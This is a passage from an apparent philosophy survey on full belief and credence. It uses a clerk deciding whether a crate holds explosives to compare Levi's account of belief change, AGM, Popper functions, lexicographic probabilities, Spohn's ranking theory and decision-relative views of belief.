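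Spohn writes in *Isaac Levi's Potentially Surprising Epistemological Picture* that, for Levi, the worlds that full belief excludes have no probability at all, rather than probability 0. Levi's formal definitions do not quite match this description. They give probability 0 to a hypothesis that conflicts with the corpus, but the agent has no credences conditional on it. On either description, the agent differs from a clerk who has never thought of explosives, because she can describe a weaker corpus that would leave the explosive worlds open.

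### A coin that never lands heads

Peter Gärdenfors suggested to Levi that full belief is credence 1. Levi accepted that an agent gives credence 1 to whatever she fully believes, but he denied that she fully believes everything to which she gives credence 1.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The probability that the game is still going after n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so the probability that the game ends is 1. But it might not end. The statement that the game will either end or go on forever also has probability 1, but it cannot be false. An agent who fully believed everything with credence 1 would have to rule out an endless game as firmly as a game that neither ends nor goes on forever. Levi (2007), *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, gives the example of an endless sequence of tosses in which the proportion of heads approaches one half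 with probability 1. Levi calls this being "almost certain", because it remains seriously possible that the proportion does not approach one half.

Equating credence 1 with full belief also leads to contradiction in another of his examples. A statistician wants to estimate an unknown quantity that could be any real number, and she spreads her credence evenly over the whole line. If she divides the line into intervals of equal length, each interval must get credence 0, since infinitely many equal positive credences would add up to more than 1. If credence 1 were full belief, she would fully believe of every interval that the quantity lies outside it, and also that it lies in one of them. This is the lottery paradox with infinitely many tickets. Some theorists would reject the example because her credences violate countable additivity, but the coin example does not require such credences.

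Levi concedes that a theorist who takes conditional credences as basic can recover an agent's full beliefs from them, by counting a proposition as seriously possible if she has credences conditional on it. He still prefers to separate full belief from credence, because full beliefs are true or false and, in his view, credences short of full belief are neither. So an agent who wants to avoid error has to consider that risk when she adopts a full belief, but not when she only adjusts a credence.

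### Infallible now, corrigible later

Levi was at first a fallibilist, but by 1971 he had concluded that an agent could regard her beliefs as infallible and still be ready to correct them. He first argued for this in *Truth, fallibility and the growth of knowledge* (1983). An agent treats a belief as infallible if she sees no serious possibility that it is false, and as incorrigible if she rules out ever giving it up. In inquiry and decision, the clerk is as certain that her crate is safe as she is of any truth of logic. The two beliefs differ only in how willing she is to give them up. According to Tamminga, Levi puts logic, mathematics and set theory in an "urcorpus" that the agent never revises, but leaves nearly everything else open to revision.

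Olsson explains that whether someone would ever willingly give up a belief she is certain is true depends on the aim of inquiry. Charles Sanders Peirce, whose account of belief and doubt Levi largely adopted, thought that inquirers should aim at the complete true theory of the world, however long it takes. The clerk is certain that this theory includes the claim that her crate is safe. If she shared Peirce's aim, she would never give up this belief, since she might not recover it later. Levi calls Peirce's aim "messianic realism" and replaces it with "secular realism", on which an inquirer should avoid error only in the next change she makes to her beliefs. Giving up a belief never introduces an error, because it adds nothing. But the inquirer loses information by giving it up, so she needs a reason to do it.

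### Adding a belief

Every justified change of full belief is, for Levi, a sequence of expansions, which add something to the corpus, and contractions, which take something away. Suppose the clerk's corpus includes three sentences about the crate:

- It came from a certain firm that makes tiles.
- The tile firm never ships explosives.
- The crate holds no explosives.

Then the detector sounds. She adds the sentence "The detector sounded" to her beliefs, and it is consistent with them. She also adds whatever follows from the enlarged set, including that the alarm was false, and conditions her credences on the alarm in the usual way.

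Levi calls this a routine expansion. The agent follows a policy, such as believing what she sees or what a witness tells her, and in Levi (2005), *Degrees of Belief*, the policy is legitimate only if she is already certain that it is reliable enough. In a deliberate expansion, she chooses between rival answers to a question and accepts some risk of error for the sake of information. Spohn gives the rule in its simplest form. Each answer h has the value

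Q(h) − q × M(h),

where Q(h) is the agent's credence in h, M(h) is the informational value of ruling h out, and q is a number between 0 and 1 that measures her boldness. She rejects each of the most specific answers whose value is negative.

A clerk who is undecided about whether a crate contains explosives can use this rule to reach full belief. Suppose ruling out either answer is worth 1/2 and her credence in explosives is 0.001. If her boldness is 0.1, the value of the answer "explosives" is 0.001 − 0.05, which is negative, so she rejects it and becomes certain that the crate is safe. If her boldness is 0.001, the value is 0.001 − 0.0005, which is positive, so she leaves the question open.

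Seidenfeld emphasises in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi* that high credence alone does not settle what an agent should believe. In the warehouse, one of a thousand crates holds explosives. If she asks which one it is, each answer has credence 1/1,000 and ruling it out is worth 1/1,000. No permitted level of boldness lets her reject any of the answers, so she avoids the lottery paradox. If she instead asks about one crate at a time with a boldness of 0.1, she will declare 980 crates safe, then stop because her credence that the next one holds the explosives has reached 1/20. She never contradicts herself, but which crates she considers safe depends on where she started. Levi accepts that what an agent should believe depends partly on the question she asks, though this seems a strange way to decide which crates are safe.

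### Giving a belief up

The clerk cannot contract simply by deleting the sentence that her crate holds no explosives, because it follows from her beliefs about the tile firm. She has to give up at least one of those beliefs as well. Levi tells her to lose as little informational value as possible. Leaving the detector aside, suppose that keeping each world excluded is worth the following amounts:

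| World | Value of excluding it |
|---|---|
| Crate from the tile firm, which never ships explosives; crate safe | 0.10 (the only world now open) |
| Crate from elsewhere; tile firm never ships explosives; crate safe | 0.05 |
| Crate from elsewhere; tile firm never ships explosives; crate explosive | 0.05 |
| Four worlds where the tile firm sometimes ships explosives | 0.20 each |

The figures are invented, but they reflect how much more she relies on her belief about the firm, which covers all its deliveries, than on her belief about where this crate came from. The smallest change that makes explosives possible is to give up the belief that this crate came from the tile firm.

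If she adds up the losses, she will reopen only the world where the crate came from elsewhere and is explosive, for a loss of 0.05. Also reopening the world where it came from elsewhere and is safe would bring the total to 0.10. But then she would believe that the crate is safe only if it came from the tile firm. If a colleague later X-rayed it and found it safe, she would have to conclude that it was full of tiles from that firm, though the X-ray gives her no reason to think so.

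Levi avoids results like this with what he calls a damped measure of information. This measure gives a corpus that leaves two alternatives open the same value as the less valuable of the two corpora that leave only one of them open. Reopening both worlds then reduces the value of her corpus by 0.05, the same as reopening either one. If she breaks ties in favour of suspending judgement, as Levi recommends for expansion, she reopens both and draws no conclusion from the X-ray about where the crate came from.

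Spohn doubts that anyone knows how to measure informational value, which for Levi depends on such things as simplicity, explanatory power and the inquirer's interests. The worry is fair because, although the clerk can plausibly say that she would rather keep a generalisation about a firm than a belief about one delivery, it is much less clear what would make 0.05 the right figure. In this example, though, the result depends mostly on how the losses are ranked.

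### How Levi differs from AGM

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the theory of belief change now known as AGM. Tamminga describes it as an elegant formalisation of some of the logic that Levi's ideas require. The basic AGM postulates for contraction, the giving up of a belief, are mostly uncontroversial. The new corpus must contain all its logical consequences, add nothing to the old one, and omit the sentence the agent gave up unless that sentence is a logical truth. If the sentence was not in the old corpus, nothing changes. Giving up either of two logically equivalent sentences must produce the same corpus.

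Levi rejects the remaining postulate, recovery, which requires that an agent who gives up a belief and then simply adds it back regain all her earlier beliefs. A clerk who obeyed recovery would conclude from the X-ray that the crate came from the tile firm, as in the additive calculation. Spohn accepts recovery, so the dispute is within belief revision theory, not only between Levi and its founders.

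Levi also disagrees with AGM about revision, in which an agent accepts something that contradicts her corpus and adjusts the rest to fit. He allows this only if she contracts first and then expands. If the clerk went directly from believing that the crate is safe to believing that it is explosive, she would deliberately replace something she was certain was true with something she was certain was false. If she first suspends judgement, she can choose between the two without assuming that either is true.

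### When to reopen a question

Levi describes two situations in which an agent has good reason to contract. One is when she has fallen into contradiction, usually through a routine expansion. For example, the clerk may be certain that the crate is safe, open it to get the packing list, and see dynamite. If she has a policy of believing her eyes, she now believes both that there are explosives in the crate and that there are none. Her corpus no longer distinguishes what is seriously possible from what is not, so she has to give something up before she can deliberate.

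The other occasion for giving up a full belief is when a rival view deserves a hearing. Suppose a colleague whose judgement the clerk respects is certain that the crate holds explosives. Both can contract to the beliefs they share, which leave the contents open, and then investigate together without either assuming that the other is wrong. Levi thinks that such common ground is always available in principle. He therefore rejects the suggestion, which he finds in Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, that there may be no neutral standpoint from which to compare rival theories.

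An alarm by itself gives her neither reason. A false alarm was always possible, so the alarm contradicts nothing in her corpus, and she concludes that it was false. She can conclude the same about ten alarms, but she still believes that all ten sounded. If she later decides to contract and no longer takes the crate to be safe, her confirmational commitment gives her the credence she would have had if she had never excluded explosives. After ten alarms, the odds on explosives are then about 90 million billion to one. Contraction therefore restores the effect of all the evidence she had explained away, which conditioning cannot do.

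### If it can change, can't it be wrong?

Many philosophers find the combination of infallibility and corrigibility hard to accept. In *Fallible is as fallible does*, Scheffler (1983) mocked Levi for using pragmatism to declare the quest for certainty "always and everywhere successful". One argument against Levi is that people have been certain of many theories that turned out to be false, so we should expect some of our own certainties to be false too.

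Levi replies that this argument undermines itself. We know about past errors only because we judge old theories by what we believe now. If our present beliefs may be false, then our belief that the old theories were false may be false too. We also cannot treat that one belief as evidence and ignore the rest, because our total evidence is our whole corpus of beliefs.

The reply shows that an agent cannot consistently be certain of everything in her corpus and also suspect that some of it is false. When she calls a belief corrigible, she admits only that she might give it up, which from her present point of view would mean giving up a truth. But this does not show that she should be certain of so much in the first place. If one in fifty of the crates the clerk was certain about last year turned out to hold explosives, that seems to be a reason for her to be less bold this year. Under Levi's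 rules, she can respond by lowering q when she decides what to believe next, but once she is certain about a crate, her record does not count against that belief.

### Bets that nobody should take

An agent with credence 1 in a proposition should apparently bet anything on it, as in the case of Millard Fillmore and the million dollars. Levi himself had made a similar point in an article with Sidney Morgenbesser, which Kyburg quotes in *Full Belief*. They consider a bet that pays a small prize if a contingent proposition is true, but if it is false, the agent dies. No rational person would take the bet, they argued, so believing something cannot be a disposition to act as if it were true in all circumstances.

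Levi can therefore say that full belief does not commit an agent to accepting every bet. As Spohn puts it, full beliefs have probability 1 "by default", because they set the frame within which the agent assigns probabilities. Levi also denies that an agent has the same betting rate in every context, since a change in her information may change which bets she will take. He was discussing bets on an agent's own choices, but the point applies more widely. A stranger who offers the clerk a penny against her life probably knows something about the crate, so the clerk has good reason to stop being certain about it.

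This helps less with the lift, where nobody offers the clerk a bet. She stands to gain 2 if the crate is safe and lose about 100,000 if it isn't, but these stakes are no evidence about its contents. As long as she fully believes the crate is safe, the possible loss doesn't enter her calculation, however large it is. Calling her credence a default doesn't change that calculation. To carry the crate by hand because of the stakes, she would have to contract because of them, and that is not one of Levi's two occasions for contraction. Kyburg's own solution is to limit full belief to decisions where the ratio of risk to gain stays below some bound, which ties belief to a context in a way Levi did not.

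### What could make her change her mind?

An agent who is certain that the crate is safe rules out the possibility that it isn't, so it is hard to see what reason she could give herself for reopening the question. Kyburg finds Levi's grounds for giving up full beliefs (contraction) less clear than his grounds for adding them (expansion), although he accepts that a contradiction is a reason to give some up.

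Olsson objected that an agent whose beliefs are inconsistent has nothing to reason from, even when she is working out how to restore consistency. Gärdenfors called this condition "epistemic hell". In *Contracting from epistemic hell is routine* (2003), Levi admitted that she cannot deliberate her way out and has to follow a routine she chose while her beliefs were still consistent. For instance, a clerk might decide in advance to trust what she sees over the packing list.

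When a rival view deserves a hearing but the agent's beliefs are consistent, Levi holds that her reason for giving up a belief need not be doubt. According to Seidenfeld, her reason is respect for the other person's opinion, even though she judges that opinion to be certainly false. This explanation works well for two scientists who have to collaborate, but less well for the clerk who is alone with ten alarms, because a detector has no opinion to respect.

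Her best reason is probably that her present beliefs explain the alarms badly. If the crate is safe, she has witnessed ten independent accidents, and if it isn't, the detector was working. Levi allows an inquirer to look many steps ahead in her search for information, so she can give up a belief now in the hope of finding a better explanation later. The clerk can offer this reason while she is still certain that the crate is safe.

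But she can also foresee that once she contracts, her credence in explosives will be almost 1, and with almost any degree of boldness she will then come to believe fully that the crate holds explosives. By her current beliefs, that would be a mistake. Levi's secular realism permits her to ignore it because it comes one step after the contraction. Caring about error only at the next step is consistent, but it is odd when she can foresee an error at the step after that.

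The clerk could avoid this predicament by adopting a routine before she forms any belief about the crate, such as reopening the question whenever the detector sounds twice. Explosives are still a serious possibility for her then, so she can see why the routine is sensible. Levi proposed routines for giving up beliefs only as a way out of inconsistency, but nothing in his account seems to rule out using them more widely. To adopt one, though, she must already have thought of the kind of evidence that should change her mind.

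## The view that excluded worlds keep a lower rank

Levi's clerk has to give up her belief that the crate is safe before the alarms can count against it, and it is unclear what should prompt her to do so. She would avoid this problem if she had decided in advance what to believe if she turned out to be wrong. She could then exclude the explosive worlds but keep them in some order, so that evidence could bring them back. Philosophers and economists have developed three ways of doing this: primitive conditional probabilities, lexicographic probabilities and ranking functions. All three let her restore the explosive worlds when she lifts the lid and sees dynamite, but only ranking functions let her learn from a run of alarms.

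### Credence given something that has none

Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi started from conditional credences instead of defining them by the ratio in Bayes' rule, which has no value when the evidence has zero credence. On their approach an agent simply has a credence in A given B, written c(A | B), and her ordinary credence in A is her credence in A given something trivially true. Earman, in *Believing the Unbelievable*, lists the rules for the simplest version, in which B can be any proposition that is true in at least one world:

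- For any fixed B, the numbers c(A | B) obey the axioms of probability.
- c(B | B) = 1.
- If A entails B and B entails C, then c(A | C) = c(A | B) × c(B | C).

Philosophers usually call these Popper functions, although strictly speaking a Popper function may leave out some choices of B.

When c(B | C) is above zero, dividing by it turns the last rule into the familiar ratio. When c(B | C) is zero, c(A | C) is zero too, and the rule reduces to 0 = c(A | B) × 0. Any value of c(A | B) satisfies this, so the agent can choose one freely. Suppose the clerk has credence 0 in finding what looks like dynamite under the lid. Her credence in explosives given that she finds it can still be 0.99, with the other 0.01 in a film prop. If she does find it, her credence in explosives becomes 0.99.

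### Two levels of probability

*Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) describes an agent who has a list of probability distributions instead of one. She compares two acts by their expected utilities under the first distribution. She moves to the second distribution only if these are equal, and so on down the list, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second.

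Their example is a die that could land on a face, an edge or a corner. The first distribution gives each of the six faces 1/6, and the second gives each of the twelve edges 1/12. The agent can choose a bet that wins on face 1 or a bet that wins on face 2 or any edge. If both bets pay $1, they tie under the first distribution, and she prefers the one that includes the edges. If the prize for face 1 rises above $1 by any amount, she prefers to bet on face 1, so no prize for that bet makes her exactly indifferent.

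For the clerk, two levels might look like this:

| World | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| No explosives, silence | 0.99 | 0 |
| No explosives, alarm | 0.01 | 0 |
| Explosives, silence | 0 | 0.01 |
| Explosives, alarm | 0 | 0.99 |

Before she switches the detector on, the lift is worth 10 at the first level and −100,000 at the second, while carrying the crate is worth 8 at both. She takes the lift because 10 is more than 8, and she uses the second level only to break ties. If her employer paid 2 extra for carrying the crate, the acts would tie at 10 on the first level, and the second level would lead her to carry it. If he paid a penny less than that, she would take the lift.

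Under this rule, the clerk refuses the colleague who asked for a free promise of $1,000 if the crate holds explosives, because making the promise is worth 0 at the first level and −1,000 at the second, while refusing is worth 0 at both. Economists use the term admissibility for the general requirement that an agent not choose an act that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Blume and colleagues prove that an agent with lexicographic probabilities satisfies this requirement if every world has positive probability at some level, although their results cover only finitely many worlds. But the clerk would still make the promise for one cent, just like an agent with zero credence in explosives. An agent who gives every world ordinary positive credence has to weigh gains in one world against losses in any other, and Blume and colleagues give up this feature of the standard theory.

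Lexicographic probabilities are closely related to Popper functions. If no world has positive probability at more than one level, the second level describes what the agent would think if she learned that no first-level world was actual. But conditional credences do not break ties. Given that one of the two bets on the die wins, each has probability 1/2, although the edges give one of them extra ways to win. Thong's counterexample has the same form. Someone picks a real number between 0 and 1 at random. We compare the range from 0.1 to 0.2, including 0.1 but not 0.2, with the range from 0.8 to 0.9, including both endpoints. An agent who considers each number's being picked more likely than a contradiction should be more confident in the range that includes both endpoints. But each range has credence 0.1, and credence 0.5 given that the number falls in one of them.

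### Why alarms never reach the second level

When the agent gets new evidence, she discards every distribution that gave it probability 0 and conditions the rest on it. If the clerk opens the crate and finds explosives, she discards the first level, which gave explosives probability 0. The second level takes its place. The lift is now worth −100,000, so she carries the crate.

An alarm has probability 0.01 at the first level, so she keeps that level and conditions it on the alarm. She becomes certain, at the first level, that the crate is safe and the alarm false. All the probability at the second level is now on the world with explosives and an alarm, but that level still ranks second, so she still takes the lift. If she allows for further independent alarms, even ten false ones in a row have a first-level probability above zero, so the second level never moves up, however many alarms she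 hears.

Using a Popper function doesn't help her. Her credence in an alarm is 0.01, so the usual ratio formula still applies, and her credence in explosives given an alarm must be 0. This also matches the result for the clerk with an infinitesimal credence in explosives, as expected, because lexicographic preferences can always be represented with infinitesimal probabilities.

She could try setting up her levels differently. At the first level, she is certain that the crate is safe and that the detector will stay silent. The second level contains her original open-minded credences, including 0.001 for explosives. An alarm now has probability 0 at the first level, so if one sounds, she discards that level. Her credence in explosives then becomes 0.09, just as if she had never excluded anything.

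Popper functions and lexicographic probabilities let an agent recover an excluded world only when the evidence itself had probability zero. So a clerk who was certain that the detector would stay silent learns from an alarm, while a clerk who admitted that it might go off by mistake does not, which seems backwards. Most evidence against a settled belief had some positive probability beforehand, because people usually know that instruments fail and witnesses get things wrong.

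### Ranks instead of probabilities

*A Survey of Ranking Theory* (Spohn 2009) describes a theory that Spohn first presented in 1983. The theory grades disbelief with numbers that do not behave like probabilities. Each world has a rank of zero or more, and at least one world has rank zero. The higher a world's rank, the more firmly the agent disbelieves that it is actual. The rank of a proposition is the lowest rank of any world where it is true, and a contradiction has infinite rank. The agent believes a proposition if its negation has a rank above zero, and suspends judgement if the proposition and its negation both have rank zero.

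Suppose the clerk ranks her four worlds as follows:

- no explosives and silence: 0
- no explosives and an alarm: 1
- explosives and an alarm: 3
- explosives and silence: 4

The lowest rank of an explosive world is 3, so she believes the crate is safe. She also believes, less firmly, that the detector will stay silent.

Her beliefs are always consistent and include whatever they jointly entail, so the lottery paradox does not arise. If she knows that one of a thousand crates holds explosives, the proposition that at least one does has rank 0. Its rank is the lowest of the ranks of the thousand propositions that a given crate holds them, so at least one of those ranks is also 0. If she has no reason to treat the crates differently, all thousand propositions have rank 0, and she suspends judgement about each.

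The conditional rank of B given A is the rank of "A and B" minus the rank of A. After an alarm, the two worlds left have ranks 1 and 3. Subtracting 1, the rank of an alarm, gives 0 for the safe world and 2 for the explosive one. Each further independent alarm has rank 1 if the crate is safe and rank 0 if it is not, so the ranks keep shifting:

| Alarms heard | Rank of "no explosives" | Rank of "explosives" | What she believes |
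|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | The crate is safe |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | The crate is safe |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | The crate is safe |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | The crate holds explosives |

The alarms add up because false alarms and explosives are on the same scale. Three false alarms together are as hard to believe as one crate of explosives. In the lexicographic system, false alarms were improbable, but no number of them was as improbable as explosives.

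### How firmly to believe the evidence

If the clerk updated by conditional ranks alone, she would become certain of every alarm she hears. The alarm's denial would get infinite rank, and no later evidence could cast doubt on the alarm. Spohn therefore lets evidence be more or less firm. One can learn that there are tigers in the Amazon jungle from a sensational newspaper, from an article in *Nature*, or by going there and seeing them, and each source makes the belief firmer than the last.

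He gives two versions of the updating rule, both modelled on Jeffrey's. In the first, firmness measures how strongly the agent believes A after the update. If the evidence for A has firmness x, the agent shifts the worlds where A is true so that the lowest has rank 0, and the remaining worlds so that the lowest has rank x. This suits a single report, but not a series of alarms. If every alarm made the clerk believe with firmness 1 that there were explosives, she would change her mind at the first alarm, and the tenth would have no further effect.

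In the other version, which Spohn credits to Prakash Shenoy, x is the strength of the evidence. The worlds where A is true improve by x ranks relative to the rest, whatever their ranks were before. Each alarm in the table improves the explosive worlds by 1 relative to the safe ones. The order in which she receives evidence makes no difference, and she can undo any step. If she finds out that one of the four alarms came from a lorry reversing outside, she improves the safe worlds by 1 and goes back to suspending judgement.

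The example works only because the clerk already disbelieves in false alarms. If a false alarm had rank 0, because she knows that the detector often misfires, an alarm would leave the rank of explosives at 3. This looks like the trouble with lexicographic probabilities again. Spohn's solution is to let disbelief start at some rank above zero, which he notes works equally well in the theory. Suppose she disbelieves only what has a rank above 2. Then she does not disbelieve in a false alarm at rank 1, but she still disbelieves in explosives at rank 3. After one alarm she suspends judgement, and after the sixth she believes that the crate holds explosives.

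The numbers are arbitrary only in their unit. Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, in *Ranking Theory*, report a result by Matthias Hild and Spohn that if someone gives up beliefs in the way the theory prescribes, the way she gives them up, one after another, determines the ratios between her ranks. Ranks of 3 for explosives and 1 for a false alarm are therefore equivalent to ranks of 6 and 2. Either way, explosives are three times as hard for her to believe as a false alarm, and that ratio determines how many alarms it takes to change her mind.

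Kern-Isberner and colleagues resist reading ranks as rough orders of magnitude of improbability, because the lottery paradox would return if believing something meant giving it a probability slightly below 1. The reading is natural because most laws of probability become laws of ranks when we replace sums with minimums and products with sums. Without that reading, the clerk cannot multiply ranks by payoffs to get an expected utility. She could act on whatever she believes, and so use the lift until the third alarm, but then she believes nothing about the contents of the crate and needs some other way to decide.

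### Earman's complaint

Earman argues that Popper functions solve the problem of zero-credence evidence for one update at most. Suppose the clerk opens the crate and conditions on its containing dynamite. All safe worlds now have credence 0. If an X-ray then shows that the sticks are wax, she needs a credence conditional on the crate both containing dynamite and not containing it. No world fits that description, so her old Popper function gives her no usable credence and she has to adopt a new function.

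This gap is narrower than it may sound. If she had conditioned only on seeing what looked like dynamite, the X-ray would not have contradicted her evidence, and her original Popper function could have covered both discoveries. But nobody can be sure of always being that careful. Rescorla's scientist, for example, conditioned on a result that her assistant had misreported.

Earman's other, deeper complaint is that many different Popper functions agree on all of an agent's ordinary credences. Two clerks could both give explosives credence 0, yet on finding sticks under the lid, one would expect dynamite and the other a film prop. Earman calls telling an agent to choose a Popper function "empty advice" because it amounts to telling her to choose some way of revising her beliefs, without telling her which one or why.

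He considers combining Popper functions with Jeffrey's rule, for someone who glimpses what might be dynamite and becomes 30 per cent confident that it is. Jeffrey's formula requires her old credence in explosives given dynamite. A Popper function can supply this, though the ratio cannot. The combination works for one glimpse, but for the next she needs another Popper function, and again there are many to choose from. He is no more impressed by starting with regular credences and never becoming certain of anything, which he compares to making observations only "by dim, flickering candle light".

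Earman thinks Bayesians should accept that some possible events get zero credence and face the resulting problem directly. The problem arises when an agent has an experience that gives positive credence to some propositions that previously had none. A satisfactory theory must extend these new credences to everything else she has opinions about, and show either that only one extension is possible or that the chosen one is rational. Earman suggests that theorists could look for further norms, such as changing as little as possible, or let the answer depend on the aims of the inquiry. They could also let each agent decide for herself. He warns that this would undermine the hope that people who start with different credences will come to agree as evidence accumulates, which many Bayesians rely on to explain how science can be objective. He recommends none of the three.

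Earman does describe a case where the evidence alone determines the agent's new credences. In quantum mechanics, some measurement outcomes are certain in only one of a system's physically realistic states. Suppose an agent gives such an outcome zero credence, then observes it and becomes certain of it. If her new credences satisfy a suitable additivity rule, the observation fixes her credences about all other measurements, whatever she thought before. Earman admits that such cases are special; finding dynamite in a crate does much less to determine an agent's other credences.

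Ranking theory answers part of his complaint, though it is about belief and so does not tell a Bayesian what credences to have. If every world starts with a finite rank, and evidence always comes with finite firmness, every world keeps a finite rank. The clerk can therefore keep updating, even on evidence that contradicts what she learned before. But the theory does not require explosives to have rank 3 rather than 30. Spohn concedes that he picks the ranks in his own examples arbitrarily, just as he would have to pick plausible probabilities. Bayesians can hardly object, since many of them let agents choose their initial credences quite freely. The ranking agent also makes this choice only once, whereas Earman's agent has to make it again after each surprise.

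### Has she excluded them at all?

A clerk who assigns rank 3 to the possibility of explosives knows exactly how many alarms would change her mind, so one might doubt that she has ruled anything out.

One reason to say that she has excluded the worlds where the crate is unsafe is that she believes without qualification that it is safe, and draws conclusions from this belief. She can have a view about what would follow if she were wrong without doubting that she is right. Spohn gives the example of someone who has no idea what Tweetie is but does "not reckon with its being a penguin". She gives rank 1 to the proposition that Tweetie is a penguin and rank 4 to the proposition that it is a penguin that flies. So she already believes that if Tweetie is a penguin, it cannot fly, and she will conclude that it cannot fly if she learns that it is a penguin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia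 of Philosophy, the main insight of formal theories of full belief is that an agent's state of mind includes her dispositions to change her beliefs as well as the beliefs she currently holds. If so, anyone who can rationally give up a belief, including Levi's clerk, has some such ordering of the worlds she excludes.

The case against this view comes from decision theory. L. J. Savage counted an event as null for an agent if nothing that might happen to her in it ever affects her preferences. By this test, the explosive worlds are not null for a clerk with two levels of probability, because what happens in them can break ties between options. Blume and colleagues describe events at the lower levels as "infinitely less likely but not necessarily impossible". They wanted their theory to apply to games in which a player may be unwilling to exclude any of an opponent's moves entirely, which suggests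 that they did not regard putting an event at a lower level as excluding it.

Savage's test seems too strict for ordinary belief. Someone who would avoid the lift only if it had no advantage at all is not taking the possibility of explosives seriously. A solution to the original puzzle must let a clerk rule out the explosive worlds firmly enough to believe that the crate is safe and still change her mind after enough alarms. She can do this with ranks, but not with two levels that allow for false alarms.

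But an agent who ranks worlds must still consider them, since each one needs a rank. Bayes nets store a large probability distribution compactly by recording which questions bear on which, and ranking theory has its own version of them. This saves her some work where the questions that distinguish the worlds are independent, but she still needs an opinion on how each question bears on the others, including the ones she would like to ignore. Renzo was hurrying to return his DVD and had no time to rank worlds before excluding them.

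## The view that exclusion belongs to one decision at a time

An agent who has no time to rank worlds can still leave most of them out of the decision in front of her. On this view, a clerk who believes that her crate is safe ignores explosives while she chooses between lifting and carrying, but she still gives them a credence of 0.001 when an insurer asks about the depot's risks. Defenders of the view have to explain when ignoring a possibility is harmless and how the agent could tell.

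### Small worlds

In Savage's version of decision theory, an agent draws up a table like the clerk's, with a row for each act and a column for each state of the world. Strictly, each column should settle everything that could affect the outcome, but that would take far too many columns. Savage concluded, in a passage Ross and Schroeder quote, that "actually uncertain consequences" have to be treated as certain. He called the simplified situation in such a table a small world. Everyone who makes a decision uses one, so some exclusion is unavoidable.

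Some of the simplification comes from merging worlds. Suppose a safe crate holds tiles with probability 3/4 and glass with probability 1/4, and the lift is worth 12 for tiles but 4 for glass, which it tends to crack. The clerk can merge these worlds into one column and enter 10, the probability-weighted average of 12 and 4. Merging preserves each act's expected value, and therefore her choice, whenever each cell contains the act's weighted average across the merged worlds. She has to separate the worlds again if she learns that this crate holds glass.

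Leaving worlds out is riskier. Let ε be the total credence of the worlds she omits. Let G be the average advantage of the lift over carrying in the worlds she keeps, and H the average advantage of carrying over the lift in the worlds she omits. The lift's overall advantage is then

(1 − ε) × G − ε × H.

If G is positive, the lift is the better choice in the small world. It is also better in the full table as long as ε × H is less than (1 − ε) × G. For the crate, ε is 0.001, G is 2 and H is 100,008, so the two sides are about 100 and about 2. The clerk should therefore put the explosive world back into her decision and carry the crate. If the loss from an explosion were only 100, H would be 108 and the two sides would be about 0.11 and 2. With both worlds counted, the lift would be worth 9.89 and carrying 8, so leaving explosives out would not change her choice. Carrying becomes the better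 choice when the possible loss exceeds 1,990.

Exclusion can also affect a low-stakes choice when the options are close. Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, imagines a shopper choosing between two cans of chickpeas that are equally easy to reach and equally unlikely to have expired, so the two are tied. If he leaves out only the worlds where the first can has expired, the first can looks better. He loses nothing by taking it, but he has a reason to prefer it only because he left those worlds out.

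### Closing a question

Richard Holton compares belief with intention. Someone who decides in the morning to collect the children at four doesn't spend the day considering other arrangements, and she can build the rest of her plans around that decision. Holton argues that belief lets people with limited minds do the same with questions of fact. Someone believes that a crate is safe if its being safe is a live possibility for her and its being unsafe is not. She starts with one live possibility and adds others only as she needs them, so she never has to cut down an enormous set of worlds.

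Holton goes further than others who take this approach, because he denies that people have credences. On his view, the clerk can believe that one crate in a thousand holds explosives without treating explosives as a live possibility when she plans, because this is an ordinary belief about a probability. He cites experiments in which people heard that an animal in a story was probably a dog. They remembered the "probably", but judged the animal about as likely to chew slippers as did people who had heard that it was definitely a dog.

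Ross and Schroeder keep credences and add belief as a separate state. For them, believing something involves an automatic disposition to treat it as true in reasoning, which stops operating when a mistake would obviously have serious consequences. If the disposition always operated, Sarah, in their example, would give her allergic nephew the sandwich on the right because she believes it is safe for him.

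Treating something as true is different from choosing as one would if it were true. Suppose Renzo worries that the scanner at the station has a 1 in 10,000 chance of rejecting his ticket, which would force him to buy another. If he adds this possibility to his table, the table has four columns instead of two, and his expected costs are $4.5002 for the Broadway train and $3.0003 for the express, instead of $4.50 and $3. He takes the express either way, but in the longer calculation he treats it as very probable, not as true, that the scanner will accept his ticket.

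The distinction counts against a simpler theory, on which believing something is just having a high enough credence in it that ignoring the alternative wouldn't change one's choices. On that theory, the clerk believes that her crate is safe when she could lose 100, but not when she could lose 100,000. The theory has a problem when nothing is at stake. Ross and Schroeder consider the proposition that Salvador Dalí's moustache, when he painted *The Persistence of Memory*, was twice as wide as Cleopatra's nose was long when she met Mark Antony. For most people, no choice they face depends on their credence in this, so the theory implies that they believe both the proposition and its negation.

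Weatherson used to defend a theory of this type that also required the agent's credence to be above 1/2. He has given it up, partly because of this criticism. The extra requirement stops anyone from believing both a proposition and its negation, but someone idly watching a stream would still count as believing that the next roll of a die will be 4 or less, just because her credence is 2/3 and no decision she faces depends on the roll.

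### Credence 1 for the time being

Greco, who equates belief with credence 1, lets the propositions that have credence 1 vary with the context, and so does Roger Clarke. Staffel, in *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, shows how this could save effort. Suppose you want to know how likely it is to rain during a tennis match, but you have forgotten where the match is:

| City | Credence that the match is there | Probability of rain there |
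|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.48 | 0.7 |
| Boston | 0.48 | 0.9 |
| Los Angeles | 0.04 | 0.1 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 0.772. If you take it for granted that the match isn't in Los Angeles, the other two cities get credence 0.5 each, and the result is the average of 0.7 and 0.9, which is 0.8. You have rescaled your credences as though you had learned that the match was elsewhere. Staffel calls this pseudo-conditionalization, because you have learned nothing and can consider Los Angeles again the next time you need to.

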